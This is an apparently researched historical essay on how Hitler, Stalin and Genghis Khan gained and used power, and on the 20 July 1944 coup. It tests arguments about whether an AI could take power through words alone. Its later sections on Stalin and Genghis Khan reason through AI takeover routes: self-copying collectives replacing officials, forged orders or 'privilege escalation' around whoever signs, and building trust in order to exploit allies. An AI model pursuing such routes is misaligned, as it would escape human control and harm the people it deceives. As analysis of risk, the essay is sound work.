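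The army was still outside his control. Its officers distrusted the SA, whose leader, Ernst Röhm, wanted to absorb the army into a people's militia. At the end of June 1934 Hitler had SS men shoot Röhm and dozens of others. The army had lent the SS weapons and transport. When Hindenburg died on 2 August, Hitler took over the powers of the presidency, including the supreme command. The same day the defence minister, Werner von Blomberg, had every soldier swear unconditional obedience to Adolf Hitler by name. Earlier oaths had bound soldiers to the constitution or to the nation. Blomberg and his staff had prepared the new one themselves, partly hoping to tie Hitler to the army.

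Hitler did not have to make a speech to get the soldiers' oath of loyalty, and the soldiers bound themselves by speaking it. Ten years later, some officers whom the July 1944 conspirators approached still gave the oath as their reason for refusing to move against him.

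## Stalin: power through appointments and signatures

Ord names Stalin alongside Hitler as a man who convinced millions to fight for him, but few people in Stalin's own party thought of him as a speaker. *Stalin’s Revolutionary Career Before 1917* describes a committee man, organiser and journalist who spent more than a decade as a provincial revolutionary in the Caucasus and "accumulated great power before he acquired fame". In 1923 the Bolshevik Anatoly Lunacharsky published a widely read book of portraits of ten revolutionaries that left out Stalin. Nikita Khrushchev told a party congress in 1956 that 99% of the people in the hall had known very little about Stalin before 1924, by which time Stalin had been the party's General Secretary for nearly two years.

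### A post with visiting hours

Pravda, the party newspaper, announced the new post in a short notice, *Appointment of Stalin as General Secretary* (1922), which mostly lists visiting hours. Members could visit Stalin at the Secretariat, the party's central office, between noon and three on Tuesdays, Fridays and Saturdays. His job was to keep the personnel records, send officials to the provinces where the party needed them, and get a chaotic administration to work. Siegelbaum notes in *Lenin's Succession* that the Secretariat was not especially prestigious at the time, and that Stalin seemed to lack the brilliance and rhetorical skill people associated with the party's leader.

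Eight months after Stalin became General Secretary, the Soviet leader Vladimir Lenin, who was seriously ill, dictated the notes now known as *Lenin's Testament* (1922). He warned that Stalin now had "unlimited authority concentrated in his hands" and might not always use it with enough caution. In a postscript, he called Stalin too rude for the post and advised the party to remove him.

The usual explanation of how Stalin used the post of General Secretary is known to historians as the circular flow of power. Harris (2009), in *Stalin as General Secretary*, summarises it as an exchange in which Stalin appointed provincial party secretaries and kept them in their jobs, and they voted for him at party congresses. This worked because a provincial secretary had a good deal of influence over which delegates his province sent to the congress. The congress elected the Central Committee, which chose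 both the General Secretary and the Politburo, the small committee that ran the party and therefore the country. A General Secretary who appointed enough of the provincial secretaries could therefore count on the Central Committee's votes.

Harris doubts that Stalin filled party posts so carefully. *The Bolshevik Party Transformed* (2017) notes that the party grew from about 20,000 members in February 1917 to more than 500,000 by the mid-1920s. The Secretariat's records show an office that could barely keep up and that mostly assigned people "completely blindly". Harris found very little evidence that it chose them for their loyalty to Stalin. Patrons don't always record why they do favours, so the files can't rule out some packing of the party with loyalists, but the office knew too little about whom it was sending where to have done this very thoroughly.

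On Harris's account, the provincial secretaries supported Stalin because he offered them something they wanted. Late in 1923 Leon Trotsky, who had organised the Red Army and was one of the revolution's great orators, demanded that ordinary members elect all party committees and that the centre stop appointing officials. Many provincial secretaries were struggling with quarrelsome colleagues, tiny budgets and staff who could barely read, and Trotsky's plan would also have made them stand for election. Stalin and his allies on the Politburo told them that elections would have to wait. When a feud paralysed a local committee, the party moved the people involved to other jobs. Davies and Harris, in *Joseph Stalin*, the introduction to a collection of archival studies, say the Secretariat was valuable to Stalin as a source of information about what officials needed and wanted. Many secretaries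 had second thoughts when he imposed impossible production targets at the end of the decade, but by then they had helped to suppress the debates in which they could have objected.

In either version, the acquisition claim is weak if "words" means public speeches. Trotsky was a much better speaker than Stalin but lost to him. Trotsky was also ill for most of 1923 and seldom came to the Politburo, which sometimes had to meet at his flat, while Stalin was at the office. Trotsky lost his military post in January 1925 and his party membership in 1927.

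Argument also helped Stalin win the succession. Siegelbaum says his doctrine of "socialism in one country", which held that the Soviet Union could build socialism without waiting for revolutions abroad, made Trotsky seem to lack faith in his own country. Davies and Harris say policy debates mattered more in the succession than historians once thought. But Stalin was arguing with people who already knew him as a longtime colleague, and most of them held office themselves. He needed to satisfy a few hundred delegates, many of whom were worried about their jobs. An intelligent outsider with the same arguments would not have had a vote or even a seat in the hall.

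The failure of Lenin's explicit advice to remove Stalin shows how little persuasion could do without the power of office. The Central Committee heard the advice in May 1924, four months after Lenin's death. No one had more prestige in the party than Lenin, but he could no longer appoint or dismiss anyone. Two other Politburo members, Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev (both shot on Stalin's orders in 1936), needed Stalin as an ally against Trotsky, so they helped him keep the matter from an open debate at the congress.

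### An order with numbers in it

By the late 1930s hardly anyone questioned Stalin on a matter that interested him, and he could have people killed in large numbers by sending written orders to the provinces. The largest such operation began with a Politburo decision of 2 July 1937. Marc Jansen and Nikita Petrov trace it in *The Great Terror*, a chapter of their 2002 biography of Nikolai Yezhov, who ran the NKVD, the ministry that included the secret police. The Politburo told regional officials to register all the criminals and "kulaks" (peasants whom the state had classed as rich and dispossessed) who had come home from exile or prison. The most hostile were to be shot, and officials had five days to report their number.

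They answered with figures. Khrushchev, who then led the party in Moscow, reported 41,305 people. He put 8,500 in the first category, to be shot, and the rest in the second, to be imprisoned. Gregory writes in *Lenin's Brain* that Yezhov met Stalin fifteen times in the following weeks, sometimes for more than three hours. The result was NKVD order no. 00447, dated 30 July, which gave every region a quota for each category. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Mass Repressions* reproduces part of the table of quotas. Moscow region was given a quota of 5,000 shootings and 30,000 imprisonments, somewhat fewer than Khrushchev had reported. Jansen and Petrov give national totals of 75,950 people to be shot and 193,000 to be sent to camps or prisons.

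All of this required a long series of people to do their part. The order is detailed enough to show who they were. *NKVD Order No. 00447 (English Translation)* (Orton, 2023) gives its text, together with the Politburo's decision to approve it.

| Who had to act | What they had to do |
|---|---|
| Politburo members | Vote for the order and release 75 million roubles |
| Yezhov and his deputy, Mikhail Frinovsky | Set the quotas and collect a report from every region every five days |
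| Other ministries | Provide trains, forest land for new camps, 240 reserve officers and 150 doctors |
| Regional NKVD chiefs | Approve the lists of people to arrest |
| NKVD groups in each district | Make the arrests, interrogate the prisoners and write short indictments |
| The troika, a panel of three officials in each region | Pass sentence, usually without seeing the prisoner |
| Executioners | Shoot people on receipt of an extract from the troika's minutes and a directive signed by its chairman |

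The troika normally consisted of the regional NKVD chief, the party secretary and the prosecutor. Andrei Vyshinsky, the chief prosecutor of the Soviet Union, told his subordinates to attend its meetings and said they need not insist on legal procedure. An NKVD man from Tyumen in Siberia later testified that on some days he put 50 or 60 cases an hour to his troika. The killing took place in the basement of a building in the town. Sergei Mironov, the NKVD chief of Western Siberia, had told his district heads to look for burial places in advance. If they chose a wood, they were to cut the turf first and lay it back over the grave.

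The American Historical Association's *Archives and Research* describes eighteen surviving bound volumes of death lists from Butovo, outside Moscow, each addressed to the head of the execution squads and requiring the people involved in the shootings to sign. The books since published about the site name 20,765 victims. Most of the men who shot them can never have spoken to Stalin, and they didn't need to speak to him to carry out the killings.

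Fear explains part of this obedience. By one second-hand account, the NKVD chief of Omsk, Eduard Salyn, protested against the quotas at a conference in Moscow in July. Yezhov dismissed him within days, and the police arrested him on 10 August. But fear doesn't explain why so many officials did more than the order demanded. A regional chief could shoot fewer people than his quota without asking anyone, but needed Moscow's permission to shoot more, and the chiefs asked for it again and again. Another participant in the July conference testified that they had tried to outdo each other with gigantic figures. An officer in Western Siberia recalled that the mood "reached ecstasy" when he and his colleagues learned that their province had come second in the country for liquidating enemies. Omsk started with a quota of 1,000 shootings. In December the second man to succeed Salyn reported that his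 troika had sentenced 11,050 people to death, and asked for approval of the 50 above his limit, which Moscow had already raised several times.

The Bukovsky Archive's *1937 to 1952*, an index of Politburo papers, lists more such requests well into 1938, including one from Omsk for another 1,000. The operation was planned for four months and lasted fifteen. Jansen and Petrov, using NKVD records, give a final count of 767,397 people sentenced, 386,798 of them to death. The original order had set a fifth as many death sentences.

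Jansen and Petrov consider the operation Stalin's even though it went far beyond its original quotas, because the centre encouraged the regions to ask for more and most of them stayed within the limits they were given. The documents are incomplete. Formal Politburo decisions cover fewer than 200,000 of the additional arrests and executions, and Yezhov approved some 300,000 more without one, most likely on instructions that Stalin gave him in person or scribbled on the requests. Yezhov's authority depended on backing from above, and Stalin confirmed that backing when the party chief of the Far East seemed to doubt some arrests there, wiring him that Yezhov's orders usually had the Central Committee's approval.

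Not every part of the state was so responsive to Stalin. Davies and Harris note that even in film production, where he took an extraordinary personal interest, he had great difficulty getting people and institutions to do what he wanted. Ministries fought for their own budgets and tried to limit their obligations. While he was on holiday in the mid-1930s, the Politburo made 89% of its decisions without him. This does not refute the exercise claim, since a person can do terrible harm without controlling everything. But Stalin's words had the most effect where an organisation already existed to carry them out and its members expected to gain from doing so.

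### Waiting for the word "approved"

Stalin had never heard of most of the victims of order 00447, but he often personally signed the lists that condemned members of the elite. Yan Rachinsky, of the Russian human rights organisation Memorial, explains the procedure in *“The Lists” of Extrajudicial Convictions in the Period 1937-1938* (2019). Investigators sent summaries of their cases to Moscow, where a commission from the NKVD, the prosecutor's office and the Supreme Court decided who should go on a list and in which category. The first category meant death. A department of the NKVD prepared the list, which usually gave only names, and sent it to the Kremlin. Stalin normally signed first, followed by a few other Politburo members. The list then went to the Military College, a branch of the Supreme Court, which gave each prisoner a hearing of five to ten minutes and passed the sentence that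 the Politburo members had already approved.

Rachinsky reports that 383 such lists survive, and that 357 of them carry Stalin's signature and the word "approved" in his handwriting. He counts 43,634 names on the lists of 1937 and 1938. By Jansen and Petrov's figures, Stalin and his colleagues approved 38,679 death sentences this way, including 3,167 on 12 September 1938 alone.

One of the lists approved that day came from Stalingrad. Judges of the Military College had travelled there in August and sentenced the people on it between the 10th and the 13th, before Moscow had dealt with the list. They specified that nobody was to carry out the sentences without a special order from the court's chairman, Vasily Ulrikh. So the prisoners stayed alive for another month, although the executioners could have shot them at any time. Stalin, Vyacheslav Molotov and Andrei Zhdanov approved the list on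 12 September, Ulrikh sent a telegram on the 15th, and the executions took place on the 16th.

This is about as good as historical evidence for the exercise claim can get. Nearly everything else was in place by mid-August, but the killing did not start until the Kremlin approved it. The people who received the approval also did not need to be convinced that the prisoners were guilty. Rachinsky says such cases were not uncommon, and for remote regions Moscow sent the approved names and categories by telegraph, so officials thousands of kilometres away acted on text alone.

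Stalin could use the same power to stop the killing. In mid-November 1938 he and Molotov signed a decree that suspended the Military College's work on these cases and ended the mass operations. Soon afterwards Lavrenty Beria replaced Yezhov as head of the NKVD, the secret police. Yezhov had commanded it for two years but didn't use it to keep his job, and he was shot in 1940.

### Power as other people's willingness to act

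Critics of the argument from dictators can accept the whole Stalingrad case and say it supports their view. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, published the best-known version of that view in May 2026, in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. He describes a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person pointed out that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel adds that the same definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

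Patel takes this as a reason to distinguish intelligence from power. If intelligence means skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people don't have an unusual amount of it, and "the physicists are not running the world". He thinks power comes mostly from "having the authority and trust" to get many people to collaborate with you. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard his government as legitimate, and that government gives him authority. Patel doesn't deny that an AI could seek power, but he says that today's systems are getting smarter through training on valuable tasks such as coding, and that skill at those tasks doesn't bring much power.

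Granted power works like a key, which opens a lock because somebody made the lock to fit it. A bank opens an account to one customer's signature, and the prison in Stalingrad, in effect, opened its execution cellar to Ulrikh's. The signature may be no more complicated than a name, and studying the lock won't make an outsider the person it was made for. But an intelligent outsider can find another way in. People in computer security call this privilege escalation, which means using a flaw in a system to get access that nobody meant you to have. Against an organisation, it would mean forging the signature or getting round the person who signs.

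Stalin's system relied so heavily on telegrams that someone could have forged orders, but the forgery would have been difficult to keep up. Regions sent reports to Moscow every five days, and an NKVD chief who received a strange order could ask about it, so a forger would also have had to control the replies.

Patel's theory fits the end of Stalin's career better than the beginning. In 1924 Trotsky, Zinoviev and Kamenev all had high office and the trust of many party members, so authority alone can't explain why Stalin beat them. He seems to have been better at judging what officials wanted and when to change allies, which are abilities, though not ones that a physics exam tests.

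His comparison with physicists is also weaker than it looks. One commenter under the essay asks whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Presumably they couldn't, which suggests that intelligence matters a good deal even if the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent. Power also takes ambition, luck and a taste for risk, and the person with the best combination of these will rarely rank first in any one of them. The comparison also covers only humans, who differ from one another much less than a very advanced AI might differ from them.

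### Which replies deal with office

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who run MIRI, reject the narrow definition of intelligence. On the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer the question *Isn't intelligence overrated?* by saying that they mean "the property that separates humans from mice", not the one that separates nerds from jocks. It includes whatever lets an engineer reach the Moon or an orator move a crowd to tears. They treat charisma as a product of the brain, as Yudkowsky did in his 2007 essay, and therefore as something a machine could have too.

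Patel already concedes that whatever skills and drives Trump has could exist in a digital mind. This matters for the acquisition claim because it means that nothing in principle prevents software from learning to do what Stalin did in the 1920s, such as working out that provincial secretaries feared elections and offering to protect them. It also undermines the comforting assumption that AI will always be bad at politics.

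But neither Yudkowsky and Soares's reply nor Patel's concession addresses the point about office. Yezhov had the same brain after Beria replaced him, and knew just as much about running a secret police force, but he could no longer have anyone arrested. Charisma may be in the brain, but an office depends on other people obeying a particular person's orders, and a machine with all of Stalin's political gifts would still have to get them to obey it.

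Another possible reply is that an AI could talk to every voter individually. No human candidate can do that, and in a democracy votes lead to office, so this partly explains how software might get authority. By asking each voter what they wanted, an AI would also gather better information about this than anyone else had, a version of the advantage that Davies and Harris think Stalin got from the Secretariat. But software can't be a candidate under any existing constitution, so it would need a human proxy. The other candidates could use AI as well. And voters, like Russell's billions of listeners, don't have to obey a system just because they hear it.

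An AI that can copy itself has another way around the problem. The commenter who asked about IQ adds that a single AI is already a collective, because it can copy itself, transfer memories and share what it learns. A longer comment under the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Patel's essay describes a scenario in which thousands of nearly identical copies, with a politician's social understanding and a physicist's abstract understanding, work together in ways that humans couldn't prevent. Stalin needed officials because he couldn't write every indictment himself, and he had to give each of them a reason to cooperate. Copies that shared a goal wouldn't need to be frightened, promoted or persuaded. The longer comment assumes a shared goal, but copies might not have one after working on different things for months.

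If they did, they would not need authority over people for any job that consists of reading, writing and deciding. That covers a surprising amount of the table of who had to act on order 00447. Software could set quotas, compile lists, write indictments, pass sentences and send reports to itself every five days. It would still need robots or people to make arrests, drive the trains and fire the pistols. So copying answers the point about office for the clerks but not for the executioners, unless the executioners already take instructions from the clerks without checking who they are.

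They might not ask, if someone with authority had put the software there. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", and offers this as a better picture than a single AI outthinking everyone. It may be better, but the future it describes is not obviously safer. A company has a bank account, and its employees follow instructions because they come from the company. Amodei's warehouse worker in Leipzig would pack the same boxes even if a program in Seattle had made the decision. The program would not need to win her trust, because her employer already has it.

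## Genghis Khan: a ruler whose body mattered

Genghis Khan is a worse fit than the other two for Ord's sentence about words that convinced millions. He had no newspaper or filing system, and for most of his rise nobody around him could write. Historians usually put Mongolia's population in his day at a million or less, so he could not have talked millions of people into fighting for him. The extract in Nautilus also makes a more modest claim, that beings of merely human intelligence have sometimes acquired a substantial fraction of all global power, and he may be the best example of that.

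Most of what we know about Genghis Khan's rise comes from the Secret History of the Mongols, which an unknown author wrote for the ruling family, probably within a few decades of his death in 1227. In his full English translation, *The Secret History of the Mongols* (2015), Igor de Rachewiltz calls it an "epic chronicle". Like an epic, it begins with legendary ancestors of the Mongols, a blue-grey wolf and a fallow doe, and its characters often talk in verse. But according to World History Encyclopedia's *The Secret History of the Mongols*, comparison with Chinese and Persian sources shows that the chronicle's account of the twelfth century is generally reliable, though not in every detail and very favourable to the Mongols.

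### A wooden collar and a sable coat

His father Yesügei, a minor chief, named him Temüjin. When the boy was about nine, members of the Tatars, a rival people, poisoned Yesügei, and his followers abandoned his widow and her children. Temüjin still had some advantages of birth. His great-grandfather had been a khan, or ruler, of the Mongols, and Yesügei had sworn brotherhood with Toghrul, khan of the Kereit, one of the strongest peoples on the steppe.

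The Tayichiud, a related clan, captured Temüjin as a youth. They locked a heavy wooden collar round his neck and made him sleep in a different household each night. During a feast he hit his guard over the head with the collar, ran off and hid in the river. A man named Sorqan Shira saw him there and kept quiet. Sorqan Shira's family then burned the collar, hid Temüjin in a cart of wool while the Tayichiud searched their camp, and sent him away on a horse.

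Parts of this sound like a folk tale, but Temüjin later made Sorqan Shira one of his commanders. A voice without a body would not have needed rescuing, and software with a backup copy could have ignored its captors. Temüjin's body was mostly a nuisance to him in this episode, but it was also the reason people helped him. Sorqan Shira's sons had already loosened the collar so that he could sleep, and the whole family risked death by hiding him, which gave him good reason to trust them afterwards.

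He made his most important early friend in a similar way. Thieves took eight of the family's horses, and a young stranger called Bo'orchu left his father's herd to help him chase them. They rode for days, stole the horses back and held off a pursuer. Bo'orchu refused a share and later became one of his leading generals. He could have hired a rider for the week, but neither man would have learned from an offer of payment how the other behaved when chased.

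Before he died, Yesügei had arranged for his son Temüjin to marry Börte, and Temüjin now went to fetch her. Her family's wedding gift was a coat of black sable. Temüjin gave the coat to Toghrul and reminded him that he had been Yesügei's sworn brother, which made him a kind of father to Temüjin. Toghrul promised to bring Temüjin's scattered people back to him.

A messenger could have delivered both the coat and the speech, and the speech did much to persuade Toghrul. But it appealed to kinship through Temüjin's dead father, Yesügei, so a clever stranger could not have made the same appeal, even knowing exactly what Toghrul wanted to hear. The coat also came to Temüjin through family, as a gift from his bride's relatives.

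Soon afterwards the Merkits, another rival people, carried Börte off. In the Secret History, Toghrul and a young chief called Jamukha raised forty thousand men, a number that is hard to believe, and Temüjin rode with them into the Merkit camp at night, shouting his wife's name until she heard him and seized his reins. Rashid al-Din, who wrote a history of the Mongols in Persian a century later, left out the raid. In his version, the Merkits were at peace with Toghrul and gave Börte to him, and he sent her home. Both writers had a motive for adjusting the story, because she gave birth soon after her return and who the father was mattered to the succession. If Rashid al-Din was right, Temüjin got her back without fighting, but in either version Toghrul helped because of a relationship that had begun when two men swore an oath.

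### Two sworn brothers

Temüjin and Jamukha had sworn brotherhood as boys, exchanging knucklebones to play with and, later, arrows. After the raid they swore it again, exchanged belts and horses, and slept under one blanket. They camped together for a year and a half. Then Jamukha made a remark, which Temüjin didn't understand, about whether to camp near the mountain or the river. Börte thought it meant that Jamukha was tired of them, so they left and travelled through the night. Historians have proposed explanations ranging from a dispute over pasture to class conflict, but the text doesn't give enough evidence to choose between them.

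Families from many clans left Jamukha to follow Temüjin. One arrival, Qorchi, announced that Heaven had shown him that Temüjin would rule, and asked what he would get for the prophecy. Temüjin promised him command of ten thousand men, and Qorchi asked for thirty beautiful wives as well. He received both in 1206, about two decades later.

A voice without a body could have made Qorchi the same offer. But Qorchi still had to guess whether the speaker would ever command ten thousand men, and Temüjin's ancestry counted in his favor. The relatives who soon elected him khan of a group of Mongol clans were choosing among members of their own ruling family, so his birth made him a candidate before anyone considered his character.

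Jamukha defeated Genghis Khan in about 1187. According to the Secret History, Jamukha then boiled captives in seventy cauldrons, which so disgusted several chiefs that they joined Genghis Khan despite his defeat. The cauldrons may be an invention, but followers on the steppe did change leaders, and many of them chose a man they knew only by reputation. Software could also gain followers this way, at least once it had done something to be known for.

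The Secret History skips most of the following decade. Zhao Hong, a Chinese envoy who visited Mongol-held northern China in 1221, heard that the Jin dynasty, which ruled the north, had kept Temüjin as a slave for more than ten years. Paul Ratchnevsky, a modern biographer of Temüjin, took the report seriously. Temüjin was back by 1196, when he and Toghrul joined a Jin campaign against the Tatars. The Jin rewarded both with titles, though Toghrul's was much grander.

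Genghis Khan fought in his own battles. In 1201, when he was still called Temüjin, an arrow hit him in the neck. His companion Jelme sucked blood from the wound for much of the night, then crept half-naked into the enemy camp to find him something to drink. After the enemy scattered, a captured archer admitted shooting Temüjin's horse. Temüjin liked his honesty, took him into the army and named him Jebe, after a type of arrow. These scenes are clearly shaped to praise loyalty. Even so, Temüjin's men knew that he could die in battle alongside them, and that Jelme had chosen to keep him alive.

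### Blood in a birch-bark box

The alliance with Toghrul broke down over a marriage proposal. In about 1202 Temüjin proposed that his eldest son marry Toghrul's daughter. Toghrul's son Senggüm thought it was an attempt to take over the Kereit, and persuaded his father to join a plot to accept the proposal and seize Temüjin at the betrothal feast. Two herdsmen warned Temüjin, but the Kereit attacked anyway and beat him badly. In the summer of 1203 he retreated with the remains of his army to a lake or river called Baljuna.

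At Baljuna, Genghis Khan and his closest companions drank muddy water and swore to share hardship and success. The Secret History mentions Baljuna but not the oath, which comes from Chinese and Persian sources. Some historians used to dismiss the oath as legend, though most now accept it. The companions came from several peoples and religions, so kinship cannot explain why they stayed. Genghis Khan was as hungry as the men whose loyalty he was asking for. If he had sent the same oath by messenger from somewhere comfortable, they would have had less reason to believe it.

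Temüjin also tried words, sending Toghrul a long message that listed everything he had done for him and asked what he had done wrong. In the Secret History, Toghrul felt so ashamed that he cut his little finger, let the blood drip into a small birch-bark box and sent it to Temüjin as a sign that he meant him no harm. Senggüm answered that he would fight, and Toghrul did not stop him.

A false message did more to defeat the Kereit. Temüjin's brother Qasar had escaped to join him, leaving his wife and sons among the Kereit. Two men pretending to be Qasar's messengers told Toghrul that Qasar couldn't find Temüjin and wanted to submit. Toghrul believed them and sent a man to meet Qasar. Temüjin's warriors captured the man, rode through the night, surrounded the Kereit and defeated them after three days of fighting.

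The trick on Toghrul comes closest, of all the episodes in Genghis Khan's rise, to what writers on AI risk have in mind. Toghrul lost his kingdom after two messengers falsely told him that Qasar, whom he never saw, wanted to surrender. But he had good reason to believe them, since he was holding Qasar's family, and the victory also required an army that was already hidden nearby.

Temüjin had already defeated every major rival, and Jamukha was dead, by the time an assembly of chiefs at the source of the Onon river gave him the title Genghis Khan in 1206. The title made his rule legitimate and gave him an office that his descendants could inherit. It did not bring him to power the way Hindenburg's appointment brought Hitler to power, because the people who might have refused him had already lost.

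### Orders carried on horseback

Once in power, he organised the whole population for war in units of ten, a hundred, a thousand and ten thousand. The Secret History lists ninety-five commanders of a thousand. He let some loyal groups stay together but split up many of the peoples he had defeated and placed them under commanders he chose. Juvaini, a Persian historian who served the Mongols a generation later, wrote that moving to another unit was punishable by death. Genghis Khan could therefore give an order to a few commanders, who each told about ten subordinates, and it would soon reach a herdsman who had never met him.

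He also expanded his personal guard from a few hundred men to ten thousand. Commanders had to send their sons. The son of a commander of a thousand came with a younger brother and ten companions, and the son of a commander of a hundred with a brother and five companions. An ordinary guardsman outranked a commander of a thousand in the field, so the posting was an honour, and it trained the sons for high office. They were also hostages, kept near the khan's tent in case their fathers considered rebelling.

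With these arrangements he could send armies a very long way. When he ordered his general Sübe'etei to hunt down the sons of a Merkit chief, he told him to behave as though the two of them could still see each other. Sübe'etei was to send back any offender whom the khan knew personally and execute the rest on the spot. From 1217 another general, Muqali, ran the war in northern China, and for much of that time Genghis Khan was thousands of kilometres away in Central Asia. They communicated by mounted messenger. The network of relay stations with fresh horses probably came later, since the Secret History credits it to Genghis Khan's son Ögedei.

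Genghis Khan also began using writing after he defeated the Naiman people in 1204. According to the official Chinese history of the dynasty his grandson founded, his men caught a Naiman official named Tata-tonga running away with his master's seal. Genghis Khan asked what it was for. Tata-tonga explained that it proved an order was genuine when his master collected grain or appointed somebody, and Genghis Khan soon had seals of his own. He had fought for more than twenty years before a sealed document could be enough to get his orders obeyed.

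The end of his life also supports the exercise claim. He died in August 1227 while his army besieged the capital of Western Xia, a kingdom in what is now north-western China. In Rashid al-Din's account, he had told his commanders to hide his death and to kill the enemy ruler and the people of the city when they came out, and the commanders obeyed. Other accounts of his death differ, and several are plainly legends. If Rashid al-Din's is true, the commanders destroyed a city on his orders when he no longer had a living body.

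The shaman Kököchü, known as Teb Tenggeri, tried to gain power at Genghis Khan's court mainly by speaking. He claimed to carry messages from Heaven, and his support had helped to make Genghis Khan's title sacred. After 1206 he reported that Heaven might want the khan's brother Qasar to rule next. Genghis Khan had Qasar tied up and was questioning him when their mother arrived and stopped it. People then began leaving Temüge, the khan's youngest brother, to join the shaman. When Temüge complained, Genghis Khan let him deal with the shaman as he liked, and three wrestlers broke Teb Tenggeri's back outside the tent. His words had been powerful enough to turn a ruler against his own brother and draw in thousands of followers, but none of those followers was near enough to protect him when he was attacked.

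### What a body can pledge

A pledge is something the other side can damage or keep if you break your word. A body makes a good pledge because others can harm it, marry it into their family or hold it hostage. Temüjin repeatedly gained allies by putting himself or his relatives within their reach. After 1206, his commanders gave him their sons as pledges instead.

A defender of the argument from dictators can reply that Genghis Khan's body mattered only as a signal of commitment. On the steppe in 1200 there were no banks, courts or contracts, so a man who wanted people to trust him had little else to offer. Today a company has no body to imprison, yet strangers lend it billions, partly because they can sue it. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that being open to lawsuits is an advantage because it makes a company's promises believable. Software might likewise leave money with a third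 party, or keep small promises for years until people relied on it for large ones.

The Mongol evidence partly supports this reply. Temüjin won over Qorchi with a promise and many others through his reputation. Bodily pledges were also less dependable than the stories of loyalty suggest. Jamukha, who had slept under the same blanket as Temüjin, became his worst enemy. Toghrul, who had fought beside him for years, also turned against him. Several of the relatives who swore to obey him as khan later deserted to the Kereit. Sceptics who think that trust requires a body have to explain why physical closeness so often failed to secure it.

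But a substitute works only if the AI would really lose something by cheating. Money left with a third party works if the sum is larger than what the AI could gain, which is possible in a business deal but much harder when what it could gain is control of a country. The AI's own survival is a poor pledge if it has copies elsewhere, so the backup that would have saved it from the Tayichiud would also make it useless as a hostage.

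A reputation is worth protecting only while its owner needs other people's trust. Temüjin had to keep his promise to Qorchi in 1206 partly because every other commander was watching, and he would need commanders for the rest of his life. An AI that depended on people would have the same reason to keep its promises. If it expected to replace them with machines, they would have much less reason to trust its promises about how it would treat them afterwards, and an ally who thought about this in advance might refuse to help. Toghrul didn't think that far ahead, and an AI may need only allies who are equally short-sighted.

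Temüjin's body also mattered for reasons other than signalling. He was eligible to be khan because of his ancestors, and a stranger could not have become eligible by putting down a deposit. His children married into other ruling families, and the grandchildren belonged to both sides, which gave those families a lasting interest in his success. When the ruler of the Uyghurs submitted without a battle in 1209, Genghis Khan promised him a daughter in marriage. An AI could arrange for a human partner to marry, but the grandchildren would belong to the partner's family, and the in-laws would be loyal to that family rather than to the AI.

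## 20 July 1944: two sides giving orders by telephone and teleprinter

On 20 July 1944, officers all over German-held Europe received contradictory orders from two groups of superiors, whereas Genghis Khan's distant commanders had taken orders from only one khan. Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg, who had just tried to kill Hitler with a bomb, and a few fellow conspirators sent their orders from the Bendlerblock, an army office building in Berlin. Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia, more than 500 kilometres away, sent orders to ignore them. Few of the officers who had to choose saw Stauffenberg or Hitler that day. Most had to rely on a telephone call, a radio bulletin, or a message from a teleprinter, a machine that types out text sent along a wire. Both sides worked at a distance, so distance alone can't explain why one of them lost.

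### A genuine plan with a false report added

The conspirators could use the army's existing chain of command. In the winter of 1941–42 the army was losing men so fast that General Friedrich Olbricht's office in Berlin drew up a plan, code-named Valkyrie, to quickly mobilise the reserve army, the troops stationed inside Germany. *Coup by Teleprinter* (Jander 2019) describes how Olbricht, who opposed the regime, then extended the plan to cover unrest at home, such as a rebellion by prisoners of war. Hitler approved it. In the summer of 1943 another conspirator, Henning von Tresckow, added units that could move at short notice. From then on, the commanders of Germany's military districts reported to Olbricht's staff every Friday how many Valkyrie troops they had ready. The commanders saw these reports as routine paperwork, but the conspirators learned from them what forces a coup could use.

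The false part was to follow in a series of teleprinter messages. Stauffenberg (1944), in *Telex Message by the Conspiratorial Stauffenberg Group*, announced that Hitler was dead and accused party leaders "without frontline service" of using the moment to seize power. He put the police, the party and the armed units of the SS under army commanders. In a second message, the conspirators ordered the commanders to occupy transmitters and telephone exchanges, arrest regional party leaders and senior SS officers, and take over the concentration camps. A lieutenant who carried out these orders would have believed he was saving the state from a coup.

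Nearly all of this relied on borrowed authority. Apart from Hitler, only General Friedrich Fromm, who commanded the reserve army, could set Valkyrie in motion. Fromm knew something was going on but would not commit himself, so the conspirators sent out orders in his name. Stauffenberg, as Fromm's chief of staff, was well placed to do this. The first message carried the name of Field Marshal Erwin von Witzleben, who had no command at the time. According to Jander, the conspirators hoped he still had enough standing for front-line troops to accept him. But whoever signed the orders, soldiers would remain bound by their 1934 oath to Hitler unless he was dead or the army believed he was.

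### The day's orders

Stauffenberg attended briefings at Hitler's headquarters, so he could bring in a bomb, but he also had to lead the coup in Berlin, and he spent two and a half hours of that afternoon in an aeroplane. The conspirators had planned to send the first alarm orders before the bomb went off. They had done this on 15 July, but Stauffenberg did not set off his bomb that day, and they only just managed to pass off the alarm as an exercise (Heinemann 2020, *Das Ende des Staatsstreichs*). They could not do this again five days later, so the orders went out late.

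| Time | For the coup | For Hitler |
|---|---|---|
| About 12:40 | Stauffenberg's bomb explodes at headquarters | Hitler survives with slight injuries |
| About 16:00 | Olbricht and his chief of staff, Albrecht Mertz von Quirnheim, launch Valkyrie | Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel tells Fromm by telephone that Hitler is alive |
| About 16:30 | Stauffenberg reaches the Bendlerblock, and the conspirators lock Fromm up | |
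| From about 17:00 | | The radio reports that Hitler has survived an attack |
| 18:30 | Troops finish sealing off the government quarter | |
| About 19:00 | | Hitler telephones the major who commands those troops |
| About 21:00 | Stauffenberg is still telling the districts that Hitler is dead | Staff officers in the Bendlerblock demand an explanation |
| About 22:30 | | The staff officers use weapons and free Fromm |
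| After midnight | | A firing squad shoots Stauffenberg and three others |
| 01:00 | | Hitler speaks on the radio |

Accounts differ on some of these times. Heinemann's timeline has Mertz sending preparatory orders from two o'clock, while the German Resistance Memorial Center's *The Attempted Coup of July 20, 1944* puts the start of Valkyrie at about four. Some historians put the first radio bulletin as late as half past six. On any of these timings, the conspirators' story was the only one for just a few hours.

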